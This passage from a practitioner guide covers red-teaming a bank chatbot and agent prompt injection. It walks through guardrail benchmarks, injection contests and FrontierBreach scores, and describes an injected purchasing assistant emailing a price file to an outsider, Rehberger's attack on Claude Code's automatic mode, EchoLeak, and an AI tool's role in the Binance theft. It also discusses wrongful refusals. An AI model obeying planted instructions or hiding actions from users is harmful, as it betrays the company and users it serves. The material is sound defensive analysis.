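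Some cases are much worse than the average cost of £5 suggests. A customer who asks how a certain scam works may be falling for it at that moment, so the bank should require the chatbot to answer that harmless question, whatever the overall refusal rate. The bank should also include in its tests harmless questions from customers who mention their religion, ethnicity or disability. Al Hasan and Biswas found that Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.32% of harmless prompts that referred to Jewish people, and a bank whose chatbot did the same could face a discrimination complaint.

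The important twins need several wordings each, because a small change that keeps the meaning can turn an answer into a refusal. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) set out to measure this problem. Twins can also help reduce wrongful refusals. In *Safety for Whom?* (2026), training a model on pairs that kept the topic and changed only the request reduced them sharply.

### Choosing testers and attacks

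The bank's staff know which promises would be expensive, but the people who built the chatbot are likely to miss in testing what they missed in design. Outside red-teamers know more about attacks but less about banking. It makes sense for staff to write the scenarios and run the routine attacks, and for outsiders to spend a few days on whatever the staff didn't think of.

| Option | Best use | Main weakness |
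|---|---|---|
| In-house testing tool | Repeating known attacks after every change | Finds little that is new |
| Outside red-teamers | New attacks before launch or after a major change | Cost, and results that depend on who turns up |
| Add-on guardrail product | Blocking a kind of harm the provider doesn't cover | Measures nothing, can block honest customers, and needs testing itself |

A company can also run a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for each valid problem they report. YesWeHack, which sells such programmes, has run dozens for AI products. A bounty is good for finding failures, but it gives a poor estimate of how common they are unless someone also counts the attempts that found nothing.

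Testing should begin with plain requests and unproven claims of permission, for the reasons shown in the Talos logs. Published attacks come next. They take little effort to run, and the bank can use the same ones to compare two versions of its chatbot. But a model or filter may have been trained on them, so a large share of the test, perhaps half, should be unpublished attacks. Some testers should also be free to change their approach after reading the chatbot's replies, because adaptive attacks can succeed where a fixed list fails.

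### Do add-on guardrails hold up?

Mindgard says companies that sell add-on guardrails sometimes advertise an accuracy of 95–98% or higher. Mindgard sells testing, so it gains when buyers doubt such claims, but the doubt is reasonable because a filter that never blocks anything is 99% accurate if one message in 100 is an attack.

The best independent evidence on unseen attacks comes from *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025). Young, a university researcher, ran 1,445 prompts through ten publicly downloadable guardrail models from developers including Meta, Google and IBM. All ten did worse on the 145 prompts written for the study than on those from public collections. Qwen3Guard-8B, the most accurate overall, scored 91.0% on the public prompts and 33.8% on the new ones. Two of the ten models sometimes produced harmful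 content instead of returning a verdict.

The fall to 33.8% is too large to blame on the small sample, which has a margin of error of about eight points, but it may not all be due to novelty. The public prompts seem to have included several hundred harmless ones, which most filters handle better, while all but ten of the new prompts should have been refused. The model with the smallest drop, one of IBM's Granite Guardians, lost only 6.5 points, but F5 (2025) points out that the model's accuracy started at only 56%. F5 found a similar pattern in its own tests, where models resisted public attacks much better than new variations of them. F5 sells AI security products, so it has an interest in that result, but Young's study does not depend on F5's tests.

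Newer guardrails vary widely in how much harmless content they block. *TRACE* (2026) compared 18 of them. PolyGuard-8B missed 9.58% of unsafe prompts and wrongly flagged 9.11% of safe ones, while Google's ShieldGemma models blocked large amounts of safe content. In *Exstill* (2026), four guardrails flagged between 9.8% and 29.2% of harmless content, and the developers' own model had the lowest rate. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that the guardrails built into AI platforms often mistook code review requests for threats.

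Even for one product, the results depend heavily on the test. Meta's Llama Guard 3 caught 85% of a curated set of violations in *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), but only 54% of prompt injections aimed at an agent. In Young's study, the LlamaGuard models caught between 4.5% and 21.8% of harmful prompts. Differences in set-up may explain some of the variation, but a buyer can't tell from any of these figures how the product would do on a bank's failure list. A general-purpose filter can't recognise a false promise about overdraft fees because it has no information about what the bank charges.

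More independent tests of guardrails would help. In *NSS Labs backs AI guardrail tests amid security fears*, Knowles (2026) reported that the testing company NSS Labs published a framework for such tests in March 2026 and argued that many companies' AI systems fail basic tests. F5, AWS and Microsoft, all of which sell guardrails, supported the work. A company considering an add-on guardrail should still run its own test twice, once with the product on and once with it off, and should not share its unpublished attacks with the seller until the test is over.

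### Setting the pass mark and checking the judge

The bank should write down its pass marks before it sees any results. Otherwise, if testing finds four failures, a manager with a launch date will be tempted to set the limit at four so that the deployment passes.

The bank bases its pass marks on the losses that failures would cause. Suppose it expects 1,000 attempts a year to extract a false promise, and each success would cost it £150. A 6% success rate would cost £9,000 a year, which the bank decides it can bear. It therefore allows up to two failures in 100 varied attack conversations, because two failures would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 6%.

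With only 100 test conversations, the bank would reject many good products if it allowed no failures. A chatbot that fails 1% of the time has a 92% chance of passing if the limit is two failures, but only a 37% chance if the limit is zero. The bank does set the limit at zero for leaks of other customers' data. The account system should make that failure impossible whatever the model does, so a single case would reveal a fault that the bank has to find.

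Two employees label all 400 attack conversations separately, then settle their disagreements. At three minutes per conversation, this takes each of them about three working days. The bank then uses their labels to calibrate an AI judge for later runs. This is harder with a good chatbot, because it produces few failures. If the judge catches all nine failures in a sample, for example, it could still miss more than a quarter of such failures in general. The staff should therefore add failed answers from earlier drafts of the chatbot, or write some themselves.

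The automated judge may be unable to score some answers. Maple and colleagues ran twelve kinds of attack for the MLCommons benchmark but left one out of their results because their automated judges couldn't handle it. The bank's test is small enough for a person to read those answers.

### What the bank finds

The bank runs its first test with an add-on filter that it has on trial.

| Failure | Conversations | Most failures allowed | First test | Retest |
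|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another customer's data | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| False promise | 100 | 2 | 7 | 1 |
| Unreviewed advice or credit decision | 100 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Abuse or help with fraud | 100 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Harmless twin refused | 400 | 12 | 28 | 8 |

In testing, the bank's chatbot makes false promises and refuses harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. To fix the false promises, a programmer makes the chatbot copy every rate and fee from the bank's price list and pass all refund requests to staff. This works better than adding a line to the system prompt telling the model to be careful, because it matters less whether a customer can persuade the model to promise something it shouldn't.

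The filter causes most of the refusals. When the bank switches it off and runs the same twins again, refusals fall from 28 to 8, or from 7% to 2%. At £1,200 a year for each percentage point, the filter's extra refusals would cost £6,000 a year, which with the £12,000 licence makes £18,000. The bank expects 500 attempts a year to get abuse or help with fraud, at £300 for each success. Even if the filter lowered the success rate by ten percentage points, it would save only £15,000, so the bank drops it. A bank that worried more about one widely shared screenshot than about the average loss could reasonably keep it.

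The retest uses new attacks, because the programmer has seen the old ones. Without the filter, the chatbot passes every row. Failures on abuse and fraud rise from one to two, a difference too small to mean anything.

The whole exercise costs £15,000:

- £6,000 for 15 days of staff time
- £6,000 for two outside red-teamers for three days each
- £1,000 for the testing tool and use of the model
- £2,000 for the retest

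At the measured rates, the bank avoids £9,000 a year in costs from false promises and £18,000 in filter costs, but gives up about £1,500 of protection. The test pays for itself in the first year. The bank launches the chatbot without the filter, and staff read a sample of its conversations every week.

### Keeping the failures, and knowing when to stop

The bank keeps every confirmed failure, with its twin, in a regression suite that it reruns whenever it changes the model version, the system prompt, a filter or the data the chatbot can read. It should also run the suite every month even if it has changed nothing, because providers adjust their own classifiers, as Anthropic did several times in summer 2026. Each test needs several tries because the same question can get different answers. If an old failure comes back, the bank holds the new version back until somebody has fixed the failure.

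A test suite made only of old failures gradually goes out of date. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes how the team behind a guardrail in production deals with this. For each new threat, the team builds a test set mainly from real traffic and keeps it separate from the training data. It also tracks the guardrail's scores on six public benchmarks across updates to check whether training on a new threat has made it worse at handling others. The bank can do the same on a small scale by adding strange conversations from its weekly sample to its suite.

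Testers can stop early once the chatbot makes a third false promise, because it has then failed the test. The remaining conversations are better saved for the fixed version. Testers shouldn't stop early because things are going well, since the pass mark is based on 100 conversations. The bank also shouldn't keep retesting an unchanged chatbot until it passes. A chatbot with a true failure rate of 6% has about a 6% chance of passing any single test, but about a 25% chance of passing at least one of five.

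The bank should stop testing when no likely result would change the decision, or when skilled testers spend a day or two finding only variations on failures it already knows about. After that, money is better spent on tighter permissions or closer monitoring than on more testing. A tester who finds a jailbreak that seems to work far beyond the bank's own chatbot should stop at once and report it to the provider. Microsoft encourages testing but forbids any further use of a vulnerability after the first proof that it exists.

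## Agents that read untrusted content

Every attacker in the bank's test typed into the chat window. But many companies also run agents that read emails, documents and web pages written by outsiders, who can hide instructions in them. This attack, called prompt injection, is often a bigger risk to a company than jailbreaks.

### Who can attack, and who pays

A jailbreaker needs access to the chat, but someone attempting a prompt injection only needs to get text in front of the agent. Salbego's *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (2026) lists documents, tool results, support tickets and web pages as possible routes. Some job applicants already use their CVs this way. In *Understanding and Defending Against Resume-Based Prompt Injections in HR AI* (2025), Akdemir and Levy, who work at the job site Indeed, present real CVs containing text meant to make hiring software overrate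 the candidate. Borrowers could do the same, because an underwriting agent reads the bank statement and free-text notes they submit, along with data from outside checking services (Roelofs, Schmitt and Eber, *PIBench*, 2026).

A provider can stop a persistent jailbreaker by closing the account, but an attacker who only sends emails can write again from a new address. Repeated attempts also raise the chance of success. The Decoder reported Gray Swan's results for Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025. One strong injection attempt succeeded 4.7% of the time, ten attempts 33.6% and a hundred attempts 63%. The repetition formula would have put the last figure above 99%, but 63% is still a high risk for a company with a public inbox.

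Prompt injection usually harms the company that deployed the agent, whereas the criminals in Talos's logs mostly used AI tools against other people's websites. An injected agent uses the permissions the company gave it against the company's own files, money and customers, even when the employee using it only asked for a summary. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) links the growing risk to agents' new ability to read data in other apps and take actions.

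Models also seem to resist injections less well than direct attacks. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports that GPT-6 Sol withstood 99.99% of direct attempts to override its instructions and 97.13% of indirect ones, according to OpenAI's own figures. That is about one failure in 10,000 direct attempts and one in 35 indirect ones. The attacks in the two tests may not have been equally hard, so the comparison is rough.

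Jailbreaks remain the larger worry for some deployments. If a furniture shop's chatbot reads only the shop's own pages, for example, outsiders have almost nowhere to plant an instruction.

### From a received document to a leaked file

Suppose a manufacturer gives its purchasing staff an AI assistant that reads suppliers' quotes, searches the shared drive and sends email. An outsider submits a quote and plants in it a request for the prices the manufacturer pays other suppliers. When an employee asks the assistant to compare the week's quotes, it mistakes the planted request for an instruction it should follow. It finds the price file, emails it to the outsider and gives the employee a comparison that looks normal.

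The manufacturer could stop this attack at several points:

| Point in the attack | What could stop it | Why that might fail |
|---|---|---|
| The quote arrives | A filter that looks for planted instructions | New wordings get past it |
| The assistant reads the quote | Marking the quote as data, which the model should not obey | The model may obey it anyway |
| The model chooses its next step | Training to resist injections | Determined attackers still succeed sometimes |
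| The assistant searches the drive | Access to this tender's folder only | Someone may have saved the price file there |
| The assistant sends the email | A block on outside addresses, or a buyer's approval | The buyer may approve without reading |
| The file has gone | Logs and alerts | They can limit further losses but can't recall the file |

The filter, the marking and the training all depend on software recognising an attack. The insider-risk approach favours controls that don't depend on this, such as the folder limit and the block on outside addresses.

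The manufacturer can test the whole chain by putting a harmless dummy file on the drive, planting a request for it in a test quote, and checking whether the file is sent out. The testers should monitor outgoing traffic as well as the assistant's answer, because the answer may look normal even if the file was sent.

### How often injections succeed

In a Gray Swan contest whose results came out in March 2026, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and hid it from the user. Over three weeks, 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, which included email assistants, shopping bots and coding agents. About 3.2% of the attempts (8,648) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and a model's general ability was a poor predictor of how well it resisted attacks.

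Several AI developers and the British and American government testers took part in the research, which NIST describes as a way to see how well systems withstand attacks. The research is strong evidence that skilled people can fool any of these models, but the 3.2% figure is an average over contestants of all abilities, including people who were still learning.

An attack that works on one model may also work on its replacement. An earlier contest that Gray Swan (2025) ran with the UK's AI Security Institute produced 62,000 successful attacks in 1.8 million attempts. Zou writes in *Current State of AI Agent Security* that between 15% and 50% of attacks also worked on other models.

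Providers' own figures vary greatly with the kind of work the agent does. Digital Applied (2026), a digital agency that reviewed Anthropic's system card for Fable 5, reports that adaptive attacks on coding agents succeeded 0.41% of the time against Fable 5 and 2.09% against Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts at each scenario. For browsing, VentureBeat reported that attackers hijacked Anthropic's agent, running on Opus 4.8, 31% of the time before safeguards engaged. That test used an adaptive attacker in 129 browser environments. A company whose staff want an agent to browse the web should not rely on a coding score to judge the risk.

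Anthropic's *System Card* for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 covers coding, computer use and browsing separately, so a buyer can look up the kind of agent it plans to run. By contrast, Google's launch materials for Gemini 3 described stronger resistance to prompt injection but gave no number, according to VentureBeat. Gray Swan's public tracker now includes a separate prompt injection benchmark, which a buyer comparing agents should use instead of the tracker's weapons scores.

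A good score can also mislead because the test left out some attacks. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, has a mode that replaces the usual requests for permission with an automatic safety check. Heaton (2026), in *The safety number that was zero until someone tried*, reports that an outside firm commissioned by Anthropic tested this mode with 72 injection scenarios, running each ten times, and none succeeded. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, then designed an attack specifically for Claude Code that succeeded roughly 60% to 80% of the time on a small sample.

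Rehberger's attack led the agent to run the attacker's code through the agent's own reasonable-looking steps, without telling it to do anything harmful. A filter that searches for suspicious instructions would have found little to flag. The sample is too small to give a dependable rate.

### FrontierBreach

PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, from November 2026, is closer to office work than most tests. It takes GDPval, a public set of professional tasks, and adds attacks based on ones PromptArmor's staff had seen in real products. In one task, the agent analyses a bond portfolio and recommends a trading strategy. The attackers' goals include stealing data, installing ransomware and changing systems without authorisation. Fixed rules, rather than an AI judge, decide whether each attack succeeded.

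| Model | Attack success rate | Margin of error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% | ±2.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% | ±3.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% | ±4.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 31.4% | ±6.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% | ±6.7 |
| Grok 4.7 | 33.3% | ±6.7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 50.0% | ±7.1 |
| Grok 4.5 | 91.4% | ±4.0 |

Jailbreak resistance alone is a poor basis for choosing a model, because a model that resists jailbreaks can still be vulnerable to prompt injection. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak of GPT-5.6 Sol in its July tests, yet a third of PromptArmor's injections succeeded against it. An upgrade can lower or raise the injection success rate. It fell sharply between OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, but rose from 31.4% to 50.0% between Moonshot's Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro.

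The difference between GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 is well within the margin of error. The larger gap between them and Gemini 4 Carbon may also be less reliable than it looks. All the published percentages are consistent with 210 runs per model, which would be 42 cases run five times each. Gemini's 2.4% would then be five successful runs, and all five could come from a single case that worked every time.

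PromptArmor sells services for managing the risks of companies' AI suppliers, so it benefits when buyers find these numbers alarming. It also advertises the benchmark as having the highest success rates against leading models, which means it selected for attacks that work. The figures are therefore more useful for ranking models whose scores are far apart than for predicting how many hostile emails will succeed. PromptArmor ran every model at medium effort, so a company using another setting may get a different result.

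Other sellers' tests have found higher failure rates. *ENT-IPI Bench* (Cohen and Segal, 2026), published through the AI safety company Alice, tested eight models as workplace agents in 147 attack scenarios, and every model failed in more than half of them. These results and Gray Swan's 3.2% can both be accurate, because a contest counts every attempt, including clumsy ones, while a benchmark can consist entirely of well-made attacks. A company that expects targeted attacks should plan for a rate closer to the higher figures.

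### Limiting the damage

Since no model resists every injection, the company has to limit what an agent can do when one succeeds. The basic measure is to give the agent only the access its current task requires, known as least privilege. The purchasing assistant needs this week's quotes, so it should not be able to open salary files just because the buyer can.

The evidence for least privilege comes more from reasoning and past breaches than from experiments. Mikhalev (2026), in *Prompt Injection Evals*, put six models behind one boundary and reported that nothing left the company. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one practitioner's set-up, and another company's boundary may have holes that Mikhalev's did not.

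Restricting an agent's access makes it less convenient to use. Somebody has to decide what each task needs, and a buyer who wants the assistant to check an old contract may have to fetch the contract by hand. Coding agents are especially hard to restrict because programmers' work keeps changing. One option is to run the agent on a disposable virtual machine that holds no passwords or customer data. This would have limited the harm from an attack like Rehberger's, whether or not anyone noticed it.

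An agent can leak private data only if it has access to that data, reads text from outsiders, and has a way to send something out. Removing any one of these prevents the leak, but many useful agents need all three, such as one that answers customers' emails from their account records.

The manufacturer could split the work instead. One agent, with no access to the drive, reads the quotes and fills in a form with a price, a quantity and a delivery date. A second agent compares the forms with past contracts and never sees the original documents. If the price field accepts only a number, a planted sentence can't get through it. However, the buyer also loses anything the form has no room for, such as a supplier's warning about a coming shortage.

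Splitting the work does not stop an outsider from corrupting the answer. The applicants whose CVs Akdemir and Levy examined wanted a better assessment, and could get one without any data leaving the company. The supplier in the example could try to make its quote look cheapest. The only remedy is for someone to check the important facts against the original documents.

Human approval suits irreversible actions, such as sending a file outside the company, paying an invoice or deleting records. The successful attacks in Gray Swan's contest all hid what the agent had done, so an approver who reads only the agent's summary may approve a malicious action. The approval screen should show the recipient, attachment and amount, taken directly from the mail or payment system.

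Approval takes time, and people who see too many requests stop reading them. Claude Code's automatic mode is meant to spare programmers these interruptions. Rehberger's result shows that an automatic check can miss an attack. But a tired programmer might well have approved the same steps, since each looked reasonable. A company's approvers will be more useful if it asks them about five serious actions a day instead of 200 trivial ones.

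The remaining measure is to separate trusted instructions from data, so that the model follows the buyer's instructions and uses the quote only as information. Developers can tag outside text in the prompt, or train the model to ignore instructions that appear in it. *SecFid*, a benchmark hosted by the University of Illinois, measures whether this interferes with the user's task. It gives each model a security score for resisting injections and a fidelity score for still handling the task properly.

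Without a defence, the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B scored 47.8% for security and 96.5% for fidelity. Training it with SecAlign raised security to 99.3% but cut fidelity to 71.0%. On the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, a lighter method called ISE scored 86.0% for security and 79.7% for fidelity. Defensive Tokens, which adds special markers to the prompt, scored 98.1% for security on the same model but only 46.3% for fidelity.

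One likely reason for the loss is that ordinary documents are full of instructions. An email may ask for revised figures by Friday, and a model that has learned to disregard such sentences may leave the deadline out of its summary. Newer closed models may handle this better, but a company that adds a defence should measure both scores on its own documents. Roelofs and colleagues designed their loan benchmark this way, testing 16 models with and without tags on the untrusted content.

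This separation makes attacks rarer but still relies on the model, so a company should not treat it as a reason to give an agent wider access.

### EchoLeak

In 2025 security researchers disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software. An outsider could send an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot. If Copilot later retrieved the email while answering an ordinary question, it could send the company's data to the outsider without the employee clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said it had affected no customers.

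Copilot could read both private data and text written by outsiders, and it had a way to send data out. A customer's jailbreak test would have missed the EchoLeak flaw, because the testers would have posed as dishonest users and the attack worked through an honest one. An injection test with planted emails might have found it, but only if the testers had thought of the route the data took out. Even then, only Microsoft could have closed that route.

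Customers could control how much data there was to leak. An assistant that searches everything an employee can open will expose far more in a company where half the staff can open the finance folder. Restricting those permissions would have reduced the risk even before anyone knew about EchoLeak.

### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Binance's *Security Incident Update*, published within hours, said the cause might be an engineer's compromised laptop. A fuller report on 3 November described a longer operation in which one of Binance's own AI tools played a part.

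According to AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026), the attack began in June, when an engineer on the team that runs Binance's wallets downloaded a tool that the attackers had tampered with. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the passwords, but the attackers had already learned who worked on the wallets. In September a second engineer, who was looking for a new job, went through a fake interview and downloaded a malicious "assignment" onto a work computer.

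According to Muncaster (2026), in *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist*, the attackers reached the AI tool through the job-hunter's computer on 20 October and used it to compromise the computers of two wallet engineers. One of those computers held a token that allowed its user to deploy software. Nine days later the attackers used stolen credentials to deploy their own software, and five wallets sent out 233 million units of the currency XRP in four minutes. The last unauthorised transfer came nearly four hours after the first, partly because Binance had to build new procedures to revoke the attackers' permissions. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea denied it.

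Commentators disagree about how much AI mattered. The headline of Landymore's *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding* (2026) attributes the hack to staff letting AI write their software. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, says the only new element was the use of the victim's own AI tool. The rest, he says, was a poisoned download, a fake recruiter, reused credentials and an overly broad permission, and "none of it required a model".

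Segal's account fits the reported sequence of events better. The attackers got in through a tampered download and a fake interview, and neither Muncaster nor AsiaOne describes AI-written code as the cause. The AI tool still mattered, because it helped the attackers get from one engineer's computer to two computers that were more important. The public accounts don't establish whether they could have found another way to reach them. Segal's company sells software that detects suspicious activity on video calls, so it has an interest in drawing attention to fake interviews, but a less obvious one in playing down AI.

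It is also unclear whether the attackers had to trick the tool. They were working from an authorised engineer's computer, so their requests may have looked like any other employee's. If the tool handled them as routine requests, no guardrail failed, and neither a jailbreak test nor an injection test would have caught the problem.

A review of the tool's permissions had a better chance. Reviewers could have asked what somebody with one stolen laptop could do with the tool, and whether the tool needed any route to the wallet team's computers. Binance has since rebuilt the tool and its access controls. Other companies can do this review without a red team. They should also rehearse cutting off an agent's access, so that nobody has to work out how during a theft.

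### Weighing the score against the permissions

In an expected-loss estimate for an agent, the injection score supplies the chance of success, and the permissions determine what each success costs. Suppose the manufacturer expects ten serious injection attempts a year. If the assistant can search the whole drive and email anyone, a success costs £400,000. If it sees only the quotes and can't send anything, an attacker can at most distort a comparison, which costs £2,000. Using the FrontierBreach rates of 10.0% and 2.4% for two candidate models, the expected yearly losses are:

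| Permissions | Model with a 10.0% rate | Model with a 2.4% rate |
|---|---|---|
| Whole drive, email to anyone | £400,000 | £96,000 |
| This week's quotes, no outgoing messages | £2,000 | £480 |

Restricting the weaker model saves £398,000 a year, while switching to the stronger model without restricting it saves £304,000 and leaves an expected loss of £96,000. If the restrictions take up 100 hours of buyers' time a year at £30 an hour, they cost £3,000. With the restrictions in place, the stronger model is worth only about £1,500 a year more than the weaker one, so the manufacturer could reasonably choose between them on price or quality.

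The attempt and loss figures are invented, and the rates come from attacks that PromptArmor chose because they work. But the ranking doesn't depend much on these numbers. If both rates were a tenth as high, every figure in the table would fall by the same proportion, and the restrictions would still save about £39,800 a year on the weaker model for £3,000 of buyers' time.

The manufacturer should therefore set the permissions before it looks at the score. If the worst a fooled agent could do is distort a comparison, and a buyer would probably notice, a mediocre score is acceptable. If the agent could reveal the company's trade secrets, even a 2.4% attack success rate is too high, because ten independent attempts would have about a 22% chance of succeeding at least once.

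Some agents, such as those that pay suppliers or repair live systems, need dangerous permissions to do their job. For these agents, companies should give the score significant weight, as long as it comes from adaptive attacks on the same kind of agent. A person should still approve any action that can't be undone.

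## What contracts, certificates and insurance cover

An AI provider almost certainly won't reimburse a company for losses from a jailbreak or a prompt injection. The big providers' standard terms protect business customers against some copyright claims, but not against these losses. Insurance may cover part of them, depending on the wording of the policy.

### What the standard terms promise

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* provide Claude "as is", with no promise that its answers will be accurate or that the service will keep running. AWS (2026) disclaims warranties in much the same way. OpenAI does promise that its services will match their documentation in all material respects.

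| | Anthropic | OpenAI | AWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warranty | None on the service or its outputs | The service matches its documentation | None |
| Most it will normally pay | The customer's fees for the past 12 months | The same | 12 months' fees for the service at fault |
| Losses it won't pay for | Lost profits, revenue and data; the cost of a substitute service | Lost profits and other indirect losses, with a few exceptions | Lost profits, revenue and customers; downtime |
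| When it can suspend a customer | An attack on the service, a user's breach of the rules, a legal ban, a sharp rise in costs | A legal requirement, a breach of the rules, a security emergency | A security risk, possible liability, a serious breach, unpaid bills |
| Notice of changes | 30 days for new terms; no set period for models | Notice of any update that materially reduces what the service does | 12 months before removing a major function, except in an emergency or to comply with the law |
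| Duty to tell customers about jailbreaks | None | None | None |
| Customer data | No training on it; 30-day retention for Fable models | No training without consent; deletion within 30 days of the contract ending, with exceptions | Use only to run the service or comply with the law |

The OpenAI column is based on the May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement. A newer version took effect in January 2026, and ConductAtlas, which tracks such documents, reports that it has the same 12-month cap and exclusion of indirect losses. ConductAtlas also reported in October 2026 that Google had extended the use restrictions in its Cloud terms to cover AI agents as well as the services themselves.

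None of the three agreements in the table requires the provider to report a jailbreak, so a customer may first hear of a serious one in the news. Data protection law helps only when an incident exposes personal data, which a jailbreak by a stranger usually doesn't. In the EU, a supplier that handles personal data for a customer must report a breach to that customer without undue delay.

To sue its provider for breach of contract, a customer would have to point to a broken promise, and no provider promises to stop every jailbreak. OpenAI's warranty might help if its documentation described a filter that didn't work at all. Even then, damages would be capped based on what the customer spends rather than what it could lose. A shop that pays £50 a month for its chatbot could recover at most £600. The British shop whose chatbot gave away an 80% discount stood to lose about £6,400 on one order.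 Courts in some countries can refuse to enforce such limits, but going to court over one would cost a small company more than £600.

Anthropic accepts no liability for anything a customer loses because of a suspension, and it separately excludes the cost of buying a substitute. The August 2025 terms for customers who use Claude through Amazon already had the same wording, so those customers had little to claim if they lost work when Anthropic suspended Fable 5 in June 2026.

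OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) make customers responsible for supervising its agent features and for whatever those features do on their behalf, including purchases. AWS (2026) has a preview feature that lets agents make payments. It makes customers solely responsible for the transactions and tells them to test and monitor the feature and add safeguards such as human approval. If an instruction planted in an invoice makes an agent pay a thief, the provider will say the customer made the payment.

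### When the customer has to protect the provider

An indemnity is a contractual promise to pay another party's losses from specified claims. When customers look for the indemnity their provider gives them, they tend to overlook the one they give the provider.

Suppose a travel company runs a public assistant on Claude, and a visitor jailbreaks it into writing letters that defraud pensioners. The pensioners sue Anthropic. The visitor has broken Anthropic's usage policy, and Anthropic's terms require the travel company to defend Anthropic against claims related to its users' violations and pay any judgment. The 12-month cap does not apply to this obligation. The travel company would be excused only to the extent that the claim arose from Anthropic's own misconduct or breach of contract.

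AWS asks more of its customers, who must cover losses from third-party claims about any use of the services by them or their users, even if nobody broke a rule. In its May 2025 agreement, OpenAI asks customers to cover claims related to any application they build on its models.

OpenAI's customers also promise not to let their users "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations". A company that breaks this promise loses its protection against claims from OpenAI for indirect losses. Lawyers could argue over whether a company has "let" a user carry out a jailbreak that the company tried to prevent. The company will be in a stronger position if its terms forbid jailbreaking, it keeps logs, and it blocks offenders quickly. AWS requires customers to suspend a user immediately once they learn of a violation, so a company that can't block one visitor without switching off its whole chatbot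 risks breaching its contract.

Most companies are unlikely to face such a claim. A furniture shop's returns assistant, for example, is a poor tool for fraud, and a victim would struggle to trace a letter back to it. A company that offers strangers a general-purpose assistant should take the risk more seriously and ask a lawyer to limit the promise before signing.

### How an indemnity works and what voids it

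Providers' indemnities cover intellectual property claims, mostly over copyright. Suppose an agency uses Claude to write a brochure, and a publisher claims that the brochure copies one of its books. The agency has to tell Anthropic promptly and cooperate. Anthropic takes over the defence, chooses the lawyers, and pays the judgment or any settlement it approves. The agency can refuse a settlement that would make it admit wrongdoing. The indemnity doesn't cover the agency's own losses, such as the cost of pulping 10,000 brochures.

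| Provider | Outputs it protects | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude's, from paid use within the terms | No cover for claims that arise from changing the output or combining it with other technology or content |
| OpenAI | Those of its API and enterprise products, but not beta features | No cover if the customer or its users disabled, ignored or did not use relevant safety features |
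| Microsoft | Those of products under its copyright commitment, including Azure OpenAI | Customers must run and document tests of their own |
| AWS | Those of listed Amazon services, such as its Nova models | No cover if the customer failed to enable available filters; the customer must keep records |
| Google Cloud | Those of listed Google services and models, such as Gemini | Covers only generally available versions of the models |

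These promises cover only copyright, so none of them would apply if a prompt injection emptied a bank account, or if a jailbroken chatbot insulted a customer or gave away a product.

A company that buys access to a model through a cloud platform should check which company is indemnifying it. According to AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*, Anthropic sells Claude on Amazon's platform under its own commercial terms, so a customer there has Anthropic's indemnity and not Amazon's. Google Cloud's customers get its protection for the services it lists without amending their contracts, but the foundation models on that list are all Google's own. A customer that uses another developer's model through Google should not assume that the protection applies.

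Almost every deployment combines a model with the company's own software and data, so the wording of the exclusion for combinations matters. In Anthropic's terms, it applies only to the extent that the claim arises from the combination. The agency still has a good argument for protection if its brochure infringes because of a paragraph that Claude wrote, but probably not if it infringes because somebody put that paragraph beside a photograph the agency had no right to use.

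A company that turns off OpenAI's or AWS's own filter because it seems too strict could lose its indemnity against copyright claims. The bank in the earlier example ran no such risk, because the filter it dropped was an add-on. Before changing a provider's default settings, a company should check whether the indemnity depends on them.

### Microsoft's testing condition

Microsoft goes furthest in making evaluation a condition of protection. Its *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations*, still in force in April 2026, requires a customer using Azure OpenAI or another service with adjustable safety settings to test its own product for output that reproduces other people's content. The customer must deal with any significant copying it finds, keep a report of the results, and give Microsoft the report if it makes a claim. A customer that skipped the test may not learn that protection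 depended on it until someone sues.

The rule doesn't apply to products whose safety settings Microsoft fixes, including its Copilots, and it doesn't require anyone to test Microsoft's services directly. When Microsoft adds a requirement for an existing service, customers normally have six months to comply. The customer must also give the model a standing instruction not to infringe copyright.

To keep Microsoft's protection against copyright claims, customers whose Azure OpenAI products write open-ended text or code must leave its jailbreak filter on and set to block attacks. A company that sets the filter only to flag attacks on its writing assistant loses that protection. Microsoft does not give a reason for the requirement, but it may be that users can jailbreak a model into reproducing copyrighted text.

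A jailbreak test like the bank's would not satisfy the condition, because it checks for false promises and leaked data rather than copied text. But the same testers could also ask the model for song lyrics, news articles and passages from recent novels, and put both sets of results in one report. This is one of the few cases where a company gets a definite benefit from a test that finds nothing wrong.

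### The 30-day rule and confidential material

Anthropic's June 2026 *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* explains why the company requires 30-day retention of customer data with Fable 5. The data lets Anthropic research and stop jailbreaks, but the company admits that the policy has "real costs for us with customers". The requirement stayed in force after the suspension ended, and by November it also covered Fable 5.2.

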